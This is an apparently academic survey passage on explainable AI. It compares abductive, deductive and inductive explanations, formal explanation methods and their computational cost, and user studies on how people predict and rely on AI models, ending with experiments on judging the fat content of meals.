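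Fok and Weld describe two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The model predicts that neither borrower is likely to default, but one does. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, an officer who follows the model both times has relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she could not have told the borrowers apart. Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate when she follows whichever is more likely to be right, her own judgment or the model. An explanation computed from the recorded details could not help her distinguish the borrowers either, because it would be the same for both, whether it consisted of similar cases, weights or a rule.

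## Other meanings of the three words and doubts about the classification

Cau and colleagues would call the rule "past default and high debt, so refuse" a deductive explanation. Researchers who use logic to prove facts about classifiers would call the same two conditions an *abductive* explanation. The labels differ because Cau and colleagues name an explanation after the inference it leaves to the user, while the logicians name it after the search that produced it.

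### Guarantees that logicians call abductive

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, explain a prediction by finding a set of the input's own feature values that guarantees it. Let *v* be the input, *c* its prediction and κ(*x*) the model's output for any input *x*. A set of features *A* is *sufficient* if

κ(*x*) = *c* for every input *x* that agrees with *v* on all the features in *A*.

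A *formal abductive explanation* is a sufficient set of features that would no longer guarantee the model's output if any one of them were removed.

A program called a solver can find such a set without listing every possible input. It receives the model as a collection of mathematical constraints and starts with all the applicant's answers fixed. It then lets one answer vary at a time and searches for an input that keeps the remaining fixed answers but gets a different prediction. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), it first lets her income vary. No applicant with a past default and high debt gets a loan, so income can stay out of the explanation. Next it lets her record vary and finds (1,1,0), who has high debt and gets the loan, so it fixes the record again. When it lets her debt vary, it finds (1,0,1), who also gets the loan, so it fixes the debt again too. The result is {past default,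 high debt}, which has the same content as the deductive rule.

These explanations are called "abductive" because of the form of the search. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, define abduction as finding hypotheses that, together with a theory, entail an observation and do not contradict the theory. Here the theory is the model, the observation is the refusal and the hypotheses are feature values, so the solver goes from rule and result to case, as Peirce did with the beans on the table. But Peirce had to guess where the beans came from, whereas the lender already has the default and the debt on file, so the explanation the applicant receives is a deduction.

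Formal explanations can distinguish between models that have similar feature weights. The Shapley weights for the stricter lender, who approves only applicants with all three advantages, were in the same proportions as those for the first lender, but the formal explanations differ. Either a past default or high debt is enough for the stricter lender to refuse, so the applicant's refusal has two explanations of one feature each. Which one she receives depends on the order in which the solver releases her answers. If she receives only the explanation about debt, she may pay it off, apply again and be refused because of the past default.

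Ignatiev and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2018 with small neural networks that told one handwritten digit from another. Their solver released pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the explanations were mostly pixels near the bottom of the image. They concede that such explanations are logically correct but may not give a user a reasonable hint of why the image got its label, and they suggest starting with the pixels far from the centre. The explanations were also long, averaging 64% of the image's 784 pixels. Releasing features one by one does not always find the smallest sufficient set, and searching for the smallest takes far longer. For the digits, the solver had not found a smallest set after an hour.

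The explanations are long partly because the guarantee covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur. In the town where everyone with a past default also has high debt, the default alone would guarantee refusal for every real applicant. A solver that isn't given this fact will still include both conditions.

#### The cost on larger models

The computation an explanation requires depends heavily on the kind of model. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), there are fast exact methods for single decision trees, but the problem is NP-hard for large sets of trees, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check on a neural network is itself a problem of this difficulty, and that the number of checks grows with the number of features. To reduce the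 work, it proposes merging neurons that behave alike and running the checks on the smaller network.

Formal abductive explanations now take little computing time for tables of data like a lender's. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. A formal abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds on average for sets of trees and a quarter of a second for neural networks. The networks were tiny, with at most 1,121 adjustable numbers, but their explanations still contained about 20 features on average, which is a lot for a loan officer to read.

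Images are much harder. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tried exact methods on a seven-layer network that classifies photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, but they ran out of time or memory. FAME replaces the exact calculation with upper and lower bounds on the network's output. Any guarantee it proves holds, but it may keep pixels that it could have released. It took about 32 minutes per image and left more than half of the pixels in the explanation. The guarantee also covered only changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in the released pixels. The method therefore suits a lender's model much better than a modern image classifier, let alone a language model with billions of adjustable numbers.

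### Hempel's deductive and inductive explanations

The philosopher Carl Hempel called explanations "deductive" or "inductive" decades before XAI, according to the kind of argument the explainer gives. In the *deductive-nomological* model, which he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, an explanation is a valid argument whose premises include a general law and particular conditions, and whose conclusion is the fact to explain. For example, a copper rod grew longer because someone heated it, and copper always expands when heated. In Hempel's later *inductive-statistical* model, the law holds only for most cases, so the premises make the conclusion very probable but don't guarantee it. His example was a patient, Jones, who recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin, as nearly all such patients do.

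Hempel saw that the second model allows arguments with true premises to support opposite conclusions. If Jones has a strain that resists penicillin, for example, another argument makes it very probable that he will *not* recover. Hempel therefore required a statistical explanation to account for all the relevant information. The rule "past default, so refuse" fails this test for (1,0,1) because it ignores the steady income and low debt, which, like the resistant strain, point to the opposite outcome.

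Rules with exceptions show how much the three vocabularies differ. The table compares the loan rule with the rule that Hatwell and colleagues published for people with low earnings. The table classes a general rule about a program as a law, which Hempel might have disputed.

| Whose inference the label describes | "Past default and high debt, so refuse" (100% precise) | The low-earnings rule (97.3% precise) |
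|---|---|---|
| The user's (Cau and colleagues) | Deductive | Deductive |
| The solver's (Ignatiev and colleagues) | Abductive | Not an explanation, because it has exceptions |
| The explainer's (Hempel) | Deductive-nomological | Inductive-statistical |

### Systems that weigh the hypotheses themselves

Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diagrammatization* that ordinary explanations leave people too much work. A doctor who sees a highlighted recording of a heartbeat still has to think of the diseases that could have produced it and check each one against the highlights. Lim and colleagues want the system to do this abduction, following Peirce's later writings, by proposing several hypotheses and then testing them with rules.

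DiagramNet is a neural network that diagnoses heart-valve disease from heart sounds. Diseased valves cause extra noises called murmurs, and medical students learn to draw a murmur's loudness over time as a shape. In aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one valve, the murmur swells and fades between the two normal heart sounds. In mitral regurgitation, where blood leaks backwards through another valve, its loudness stays level. DiagramNet finds the murmur and makes a quick first diagnosis. It then fits each disease's shape to the recording, compares the fits, and combines this comparison with the first diagnosis to reach a final diagnosis. The doctor sees the shape for the chosen disease drawn over the recording and can ask to see the others.

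Lim and colleagues trained and tested DiagramNet on 1,000 recordings, divided equally among normal hearts and four diseases. It was 96.8% accurate, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary network, so reasoning through hypotheses did not reduce accuracy on this task.

In one DiagramNet example, the shapes for two diseases, mitral valve prolapse and mitral stenosis, both fit the recording well. Murmurs from mitral stenosis occur while the heart is filling, and this one occurred while it was pumping, so DiagramNet chose prolapse. But the network does not measure the phase separately. It assumes the heart was filling if its quick first diagnosis was mitral stenosis, and pumping otherwise. The rule therefore repeats the first diagnosis, although it appears to test it, and a doctor could not tell this from the diagram.

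In the user study, medical students diagnosed recordings with and without explanations. Some explanations were murmur diagrams, and others were highlights on either a spectrogram (a picture of the pitches in a sound over time) or a simpler strip that marked only the important moments. The students found the diagrams more clinically sound, useful and convincing than the highlights. Lim and colleagues kept the study qualitative because they could recruit few participants, so it is evidence of what the students thought of the explanations, not of whether diagrams lead to better diagnoses. The study also doesn't show whether the students preferred the diagrams because of the system's reasoning or because the drawings were familiar, since medical students learn murmur shapes but don't learn to read spectrograms.

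Lim and colleagues call the murmur diagram an abductive explanation because the system has done the abduction. They say the user "simply acknowledges" the result. Cau and colleagues call an explanation deductive if the user can only accept or reject it. If the doctor instead asks for all the shapes and chooses between them herself, she is reasoning abductively, even though the network and the recording are the same.

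### Where the categories overlap

The classification is also hard to apply consistently within the user studies. In the review experiment of Cau and colleagues, the abductive and deductive explanations both came from LIME. The abductive version coloured words in the review, with stronger colours for more important words. The deductive version listed the ten most important words for each of the three possible sentiments (good, average and bad), with weights for and against. So the two styles differed in how they displayed LIME's output and in how much of it they showed.

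Using one source has the advantage that neither group of participants got explanations from a more faithful method. But the word lists do not obviously count as deductive, because they leave out the rule that leads from the words to the prediction. A reader might assume that the sentiment with the most support wins, but would then be supplying the rule. In Cau and colleagues' digit experiment, the deductive explanations were sentences written by a neural network, and in their stock-trading study they were CHIRPS rules. A result for "the deductive style" may therefore be about word lists, sentences or rules.

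The border between induction and abduction is no clearer. Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation*, separate the two by how general the conclusion is. An inductive conclusion applies more widely than its premises, while an abductive one adds more specific information, usually a probable explanation. They note that, in an earlier account by Console and Saitta, one inference can be both. If generality is the test, the display does not determine which kind of inference a user makes. Someone who sees a highlight over the flag of a scrawled 7 may generalize that the program calls anything with a flag a 7, while someone who sees three similar 7s may explain only this case, concluding that the bar at the top of the digit determined the output.

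Kakas and Michael deliberately combine induction and abduction. Suppose every bean drawn from a bag has been white and then a black one comes out. They would keep the generalization by restating it as "all *normal* beans from this bag are white". Induction supplies this rule, but anyone who applies it to a new bean has to assume, by abduction, that the bean is normal. The rule "past default, so refuse" could be kept in the same way, by treating (1,0,1) as an abnormal applicant.

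#### Counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations have no agreed place in the classification. An earlier study by van der Waa and colleagues contrasted one outcome with another, and Cau and colleagues match its rules with deductive reasoning and its examples with inductive reasoning. *Diagrammatization*, by Lim and colleagues, mentions counterfactuals as something rules can provide, as a kind of example and as a separate type of explanation. All three descriptions fit the loan. The applicant could read the rule "with low debt you would have been approved", see the approved case (1,0,1), or receive a list of changes that would reverse the refusal.

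In the formal work, *contrastive* explanations are separate from abductive ones and correspond to the minimal sets of changes that Fernández-Loría and colleagues proposed. For our applicant, these are {record} and {debt}. Every formal abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive one, since otherwise the prediction could change while the features that supposedly guarantee it stayed fixed. The applicant's abductive explanation therefore contains both the record and the debt. For the stricter lender, there is one contrastive explanation, {record, debt}, and there are two abductive ones, {record} and {debt}.

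A contrastive explanation shows only that some change to those features would change the prediction if everything else stayed the same. The counterfactual explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues proposed in 2026 also list which features must stay the same for the new prediction to be certain. The applicant would learn that a clean record guarantees approval as long as she keeps her steady income, whatever happens to her debt. Neither the rule nor the formal abductive explanation included her income, but it matters a great deal to someone planning to reapply next year.

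Their own example is a model that, in loan terms, differs from this lender's only in also approving (0,0,1). The applicant (1,0,0) has the same abductive explanation under both models, but the counterfactuals differ. Low debt guarantees approval in their model whatever else changes, but in this lender's model it does so only with a steady income. In the tests on sets of trees, these explanations changed two features on average and required about eight others to stay fixed, a condition that a person who remembers the changes might well forget.

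### Evidence that the labels describe mental work

The best defence of Cau and colleagues' scheme is that its labels are meant to predict how a person has to reason about an explanation, not to sort algorithms. The same LIME output can then belong to two styles if people reason differently about it when it is shown as a coloured review than when it is shown as a list of words. On this view, it doesn't matter that the three words have other meanings. But the defence needs evidence that people's reasoning really differs, and so far there is little.

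The time people take may indicate how much reasoning an explanation leaves to them. If a deductive explanation leaves them only a judgement of trust to make, they might finish sooner than with examples in which they must find a pattern. Cau and colleagues recorded how long participants took.

| Explanation | Digits, average seconds | Reviews, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | 99 |
| Inductive | 209 | 247 |
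| Abductive | 209 | 274 |
| Deductive | 213 | 263 |

The only significant differences in time were between having no explanation and having one. Even these may be partly artificial, because participants without an explanation did not have to judge how confident the AI was. The times are not evidence that deductive explanations leave people less to do. They don't refute the defence either, since they varied widely between people and one group may have spent longer reading while another spent longer thinking.

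Differences in people's decisions would not be enough to support the classification either, because the styles also differ in content and layout. A better test would ask participants to write down what they concluded. If the classification is right, people who saw examples should report general patterns, people who saw weights should name a reason, and people who saw a rule should mostly say whether they believed it.

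Their mistakes should differ too. With the loan model, people who saw the refused cases (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) should often expect the model to refuse (1,0,1). People who saw equal weights on the default and the debt should disagree about which of the two decided the outcome. The experimenters would also need to vary the display within a style, for instance by showing the same weights to one group as coloured words and to another as a bar chart. If those two groups differed from each other as much as either differed from the people who saw a rule, the labels would describe page layout more than reasoning.

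## Predicting the model's next answer from its explanations

Another way to test what people conclude from an explanation is to ask them what the model will do next. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two versions of this test, taken from a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In *forward simulation*, participants get a new input and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict the output for a changed version of the same input. In a variant of the second test, participants make the change themselves and succeed if the output changes too. All of these are proxy tasks, and correctly predicting the model's output counts as a success even when that output is wrong.

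The loan model refused an applicant with a steady income, a past default and high debt. A reader can use the rule "past default and high debt, so refuse" to predict the model's answer for any new applicant with both faults, which is the forward test. The rule doesn't help the reader predict the answer in the counterfactual test, where the refused applicant pays off her debt.

A user could predict the decision in every case from her weights (+1/6 for income, −1/3 each for record and debt) by reversing the sign of a weight whenever the corresponding answer changes and predicting approval if the total is positive. This rule happens to give the right decision for all eight profiles. The stricter lender, who requires all three advantages, has weights in the same proportions, so the user would make the same eight predictions and get three wrong.

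### When people may decline to answer

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested their Anchors rules against LIME weights with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. Each student got rules for one model and weights for the other. For each model, the student browsed ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new people. The student did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two.

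Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students to predict only when they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision in the table is the share of their predictions that were right.

| Explanations seen | Income: precision | Income: cases answered | Rearrest: precision | Rearrest: cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| One, as weights | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
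| One, as a rule | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two, as weights | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two, as rules | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

The students also predicted how a third model would answer questions about two photographs. Their precision was 93.0% on the first photograph and 98.9% on the second when they had a rule, and 57.5% and 76.3% when they had weights. On the first photograph, students with weights were less precise than students with no explanation (61.5%). Rules were also quicker to use. After one explanation of the income model, students took an average of 13 seconds per prediction with a rule and 28.5 seconds with weights.

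Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly each explanation shows where it applies. When a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader may wrongly assume that "not" also counts as positive in a sentence containing "not good". Readers are less likely to make this mistake with a rule that requires both "not" and "bad".

The table is less favourable to rules than the photographs are. Precision was slightly higher with weights in two of the four comparisons, and students with rules answered far fewer cases. Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives roughly the share of all cases predicted correctly. After one explanation of the income model, this is 61% with weights and 43% with a rule. It is also higher with weights in the other three comparisons.

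That calculation penalizes people who decline to answer, since random guessing would get about half of those cases right. If the students had guessed at random instead of answering "I don't know", accuracy would have been higher with rules in two comparisons (72% to 66% for income after one explanation, and 71% to 64% for rearrest after two) and higher with weights in the other two (81% to 73%, and 77% to 62%). So the advantage of rules in this study was mostly that people knew when they could not predict, which matters a great deal when a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction.

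### When everyone has to answer

Hase and Bansal object that a score which leaves out unanswered cases favours very narrow rules, so they made participants predict every case. In forward simulation, they never tested people on a case whose explanation they had already seen, because LIME's display includes the predicted probability, which gives away the answer. They balanced the model's right and wrong predictions so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. They also tested everyone twice, before and after adding explanations to the same examples. They credit any improvement to the explanations, though seeing the examples a second time may have helped too.

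The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test a second time with different data and explanations, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used the same kind of income records as the Anchors study.

Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a *prototype* model, which classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. A fourth method, Decision Boundary, showed a series of small changes that would reverse the prediction. The fifth combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns divide the predictions by type of data, and the last two divide the same predictions by type of test.

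| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights) | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors (rules) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (similar cases) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and neither is precise. The 95% interval for LIME on tables runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for prototypes in the counterfactual test from about 1 to 18. Among 20 comparisons, chance would produce one significant result on average even if no explanation helped.

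The prototype result is also an imperfect test of inductive explanations. The prototype model is itself the classifier, so these participants were predicting a different model from everyone else, and their display included scores for individual features. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input, as they could in the counterfactual test. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

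An Anchors rule does not help predict the model's next answer when the changed sentence no longer meets the rule's condition. In one example, the model rated a film review sentence beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the rule's only condition was the word "bittersweet". The changed version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model's prediction became negative. LIME gave small weights to the changed words, which wrongly suggested that the prediction would stay the same. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers were correct.

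Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that people predicted the system's answers better after explanations they had rated highly. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Rules and examples in diabetes advice

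van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples in a system that gave insulin advice to people managing their own diabetes. They treated understanding, persuasion and task performance as separate outcomes, and they also divided understanding into two parts. As *Evaluating XAI* reports, rules seemed to help participants identify the factor that had decided a particular piece of advice. But neither rules nor examples taught them to predict what the system would advise next.

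Persuasion needs a separate measure because an explanation can be clear without being convincing. A rule shows the user what cutoff the system uses but gives little reason to think the cutoff is right. An example describes an earlier case in which the same advice was right or wrong, so it may persuade people even if it teaches them less about the system.

Van der Waa and colleagues expected rules to improve people's decisions on the task by helping them better understand the system's behaviour. Since participants did not learn to predict that behaviour, any improvement would have needed another cause.

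### Rules in view and rules from memory

Together, the studies from 2018 to 2021 showed no clear advantage for rules or weights, and later work has looked more closely at how people use each. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people recruited online, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension check. One neural network sorted wines into two classes by quality, and another sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Participants saw the classes labeled only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms helped them little.

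These explanations described the whole model instead of a single prediction. Some participants got a decision tree (a set of branching rules), some got a fixed weight for each of up to six features, and a third group got a mixture. The trees and the weights each matched the network's answer on 90% of the test cases. Each participant predicted the network's answer in 40 trials, then tried to reverse its answer by changing one feature in 40 more. Participants could see the explanation in some trials but not in others.

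| Test | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, forward, explanation in view | 74.8% | no significant difference from hidden |
| Wine, forward, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Mushrooms, forward, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Mushrooms, forward, explanation hidden | 63.9% | no significant difference from in view |
| Wine, reversing the answer | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Participants with a tree did much worse once they could no longer see it, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. In an earlier study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud during the same tasks, and the students' remarks suggest why. Following a tree from memory requires recalling the right feature and threshold at every branch, and one student remembered a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56. With weights, students could rely on a rough idea, such as that high alcohol and a low pH point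 to Type 2.

The kind of data mattered at least as much as the kind of explanation. Weights suited the wine data, where each feature pushes the answer fairly steadily in one direction, while the tree suited the mushroom data, where the relationships are less linear. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, which may also have helped.

People found it hard to reverse the model's answer with either explanation, and especially with the tree. Those with a tree tended to move a value only just past the threshold they remembered. But the tree only approximates the network, and the two are presumably most likely to disagree close to a threshold. A 90% match on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how often they agree on cases that somebody has deliberately moved close to a threshold.

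### Programs that stand in for participants

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to simulate the participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns to do the participant's task using explanations. The paper checks the algorithm's forward predictions against the results of Hase and Bansal's participants. Such an algorithm can show which explanations contain useful information, but it doesn't reproduce how a person would use or misread them.

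In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to model those steps for feature weights. They listened to 20 students thinking aloud and identified four strategies. Some students watched the same few features every time. Others looked at whichever features had the largest scores in the current case and recalled cases with similar values. Others added up the scores for and against each answer. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the feature values, which is a mistake because the importance of a feature depends on its value.

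The strategies that rely on memory use a formula from psychology. A remembered case *x*′ counts towards the prediction for a new case *x* with the strength

*S* = e^(−α*d*) / √*t*

where *d* is the distance between the two cases, *t* is the time since the person saw *x*′, and α is how sharply that person discriminates between cases. A case four times as old as an equally similar one counts half as much. The probability that the simulated person gives a particular answer is the total strength of the remembered cases with that answer, divided by the total strength of all the cases the person can recall.

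To test the model, Bin Rawshan and colleagues collected forward predictions from 335 people recruited online. Some never saw explanations. Others trained on ten cases with signed weights for and against each answer, and then predicted new cases with and without the weights in view. (A further group saw only how important each feature was, without its direction.)

| Data | Never saw weights | Weights in view | Trained with weights, now hidden |
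|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4% | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| Wine | 61.3% | 83.8% | 66.7% |
| Forest type | 58.0% | 94.7% | 56.6% |

The strong results for weights in the middle column have the problem that Hase and Bansal warned about. Participants saw the weights for the same case they had to predict, and adding those weights up nearly gives the model's answer. The last column better measures what people had learned. In the statistical tests in the paper's appendix, participants in that column did not do significantly better on any of the three datasets than those who had never seen weights.

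CoAX closely reproduces each group's average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.988, but is much less exact about individuals. When participants saw signed weights, it gave the answer they actually chose an average probability of about 73%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Without any explanation, the figure was about 63%. Both figures are better than those for the simple machine-learning models that Bin Rawshan and colleagues used for comparison. But on a second measure, which penalizes models with more adjustable parts, a small neural network fitted the participants who saw signed weights better than CoAX did. CoAX doesn't yet cover rules or examples.

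*Rules or Weights?* presents a related model that does cover rules. It chooses between strategies by weighing each one's chance of giving the right answer against the time it would take. Its correlation with the group averages was 0.91 for forward prediction and 0.72 for reversing the answer. When simulated people with a tree had to reverse an answer, they often didn't reason from the tree. In about 43% of trials they repeated an earlier change, which was quick but usually the least accurate strategy.

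*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) used multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, in place of human participants. It adapted five published human studies for 14 models and tested whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average was 0.65 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). GPT-5 mini had the highest average (0.88), ahead of the larger GPT-5 (0.71).

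In the study closest to forward simulation, people learned about blood alcohol content and then made predictions for new cases. Those who learned from counterfactual examples were right 63.6% of the time, those who learned from statements about causes 61.4%, and those who got neither 59.0%. When Kenny and colleagues tested language models, they replaced blood alcohol content with invented data because the models might already have learned the real formula. Eight of the 14 models ranked the three conditions exactly as people had, and 13 agreed with people more than they disagreed. Random rankings would have produced about two exact matches and seven models that agreed more than they disagreed. This comparison overstates the evidence, because language models resemble one another and are likely to make the same mistakes.

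Another of the five studies compared similar cases with LIME weights in an actual task, judging someone's income with a model's help. People did best with similar cases and worst with weights, and all 14 language models tended towards the same order. None of the five studies compared rules with weights for learning to predict a model.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model can be wrong about people and still rank explanations correctly, as long as it is wrong by a similar amount for each one. When the true difference is small, the errors have to be very similar. In the blood alcohol study, the best two conditions were 2.2 points apart, so a language model that overestimated the second-best condition by 3 points more than the best would reverse their order. The method is useful for choosing which explanations to test on people, and Kenny and colleagues recommend it for that, not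 as a replacement for user studies.

### Which style helps with which cases

When a new case meets the conditions of a precise rule, the rule is the best basis for predicting the model's answer. This conclusion is fairly secure because it depends only partly on experiments. A precise rule by definition matches the model's answer in nearly all the cases it covers, so people only have to notice that it applies. The students in the Anchors study generally noticed, at least while the explanation was fresh in their minds. The wine and mushroom experiment showed that a rule is less dependable when people have to remember it.

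When a case falls outside a rule's conditions, feature weights probably help people more than the rule does, but the evidence is weak. On tabular data, Hase and Bansal's participants gained 11 points from LIME, which gives weights, and 5 from Anchors, which gives rules. The uncertainty around each figure is larger than the gap between them. On text, no style of explanation clearly helped. Similar cases may help most when people predict how changing a case they can still see will affect the model's answer, but the only evidence is one barely significant result from an unusual classifier.

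A stronger experiment would take examples, weights and rules from the same model, and score the cases a rule covers separately from those it doesn't. It would also hide the explanation of the case people are asked to predict, since they could otherwise read the answer from it without inferring anything.

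## Judging the fat content of meals

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to actual tasks. They gave one group proxy tasks and another group actual tasks, with the same photographs of food and almost the same explanations. Their experiment was also an early one to label its explanations "inductive" and "deductive".

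Each participant saw 24 plates of food. For each one, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI that answered this question so they could choose its mistakes. The simulated AI was wrong on six plates, always at the same points in the sequence, for an accuracy of 75%. Participants who got explanations saw one style for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12, with three AI errors in each set.

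The inductive explanation was four photographs of other plates that the AI had supposedly identified as similar. The deductive explanation was a list of the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognized. In the actual task, each explanation also included a line of text stating whether the four plates or the listed ingredients reached the fat threshold.

### Churros and sweet potato fries

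The simulated AI mistook a plate of churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce and recommended the wrong answer. Participants could discover the mistake by comparing the churros with the four supposedly similar plates. An ingredient list for the same plate would have named the fries and the sauce.

A viewer shown photographs compares shapes and textures without having to name anything, but churros and fries look alike, and in a hurry she may see five matching plates. The words "sweet potato fries" plainly don't describe churros, but a viewer shown the words instead has to read them, recognize the churros herself and notice the conflict. The statement about the four plates' fat content doesn't help, because it always agrees with the recommendation.

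The simulated errors seem always to have come with a visible mistake about the food, so a viewer who found the mistake could have reversed the recommendation. A real classifier's wrong answer, however, can come with a sensible-looking explanation, as with the loan refusals.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. Their accuracy was 64% with either style of explanation. This is poor, because anyone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the true answer would have scored 75%. On the plates the AI judged wrongly, accuracy was 40% with examples and 41% with ingredients, below the 50% expected from guessing. These figures imply an accuracy of about 72% on the plates it judged correctly, so participants also predicted errors that the AI did not make.

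After each plate, participants said whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients. When these were inappropriate, participants still accepted the examples 47% of the time and the ingredients 50% of the time. The difference was not significant, so people who had to study the explanations seem to have missed mistakes about equally often with both styles.

In the actual task, 102 other participants gave their own answers without knowing the true fat content. The 18 who worked without the AI were right 46% of the time, and the 19 who saw only its recommendations were right 68% of the time. The 65 who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. Explanations improved decisions, but people who saw them did no better than if they had always followed the AI.

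| Participants' accuracy | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| When the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| All plates, calculated from the rows above | 74% | 73% |

Only the difference in the middle row is statistically significant. Because there were two possible answers, it means participants followed wrong recommendations 37% of the time with examples and 52% of the time with ingredients. This gap has little effect on overall accuracy because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the plates. If the small difference in the top row is real, ingredients would give better overall accuracy than examples with an AI that was right more than about 83% of the time.

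Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people who saw recommendations without explanations followed the wrong ones, so it is unclear whether the photographs made people more careful or the ingredient lists made them less careful. Each person also saw only three errors per style. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, which makes a fluke less likely. Results may still differ on other tasks. Cau and colleagues found that examples increased overreliance with handwritten digits.

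Some researchers still defend proxy tasks. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accepts that these tasks may not show how well people decide with an AI's help, but calls the ability to predict the AI's decisions a minimal requirement. It argues that explanations that can't support even this are unlikely to improve people's decisions. The meal results fit this argument poorly, because participants predicted the AI badly with explanations that improved other people's decisions. But the argument is about settings where people have no knowledge or visual intuition to draw on, and people judging meals already know something about food.

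### Trust, preference and performance

The two tasks differed most in how participants rated the explanations. People who predicted the AI's decisions favoured the examples, while people who made the decisions themselves favoured the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the actual decision-making task in person while thinking aloud, and this group favoured the examples.

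| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding online (65 people) | Deciding aloud (11 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted more | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) | Examples (9 of 11) |
| Preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) | Examples (8 of 11) |
| Less demanding or easier to understand | Examples (61%) | Not reported | Examples (10 of 11) |

In the online actual task, people therefore put more trust in the style with which they caught fewer errors. The differences in trust were small, though. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.68 with ingredients and 3.44 with examples. (In the proxy task it was 3.40 and 3.55.)

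These averages don't show that the individuals who trusted the AI most made the worst decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a follow-up that also used meals and a simulated AI, comes closer to showing this. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong. That is partly what trust means, since a trusting person will follow bad advice as well as good. But then trust should also correlate with following the AI when it is right, and the follow-up found no significant correlation between the two.

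Similarly, in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A trust rating therefore gives some indication of whether people will follow the AI's advice, but it doesn't measure whether following it is the right decision.

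People's preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations help them make better decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave 26 people both LIME weights and similar cases. Eleven preferred the weights, often because they were easier to take in, but seven of those eleven made better decisions with the similar cases.

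### The mental-effort account

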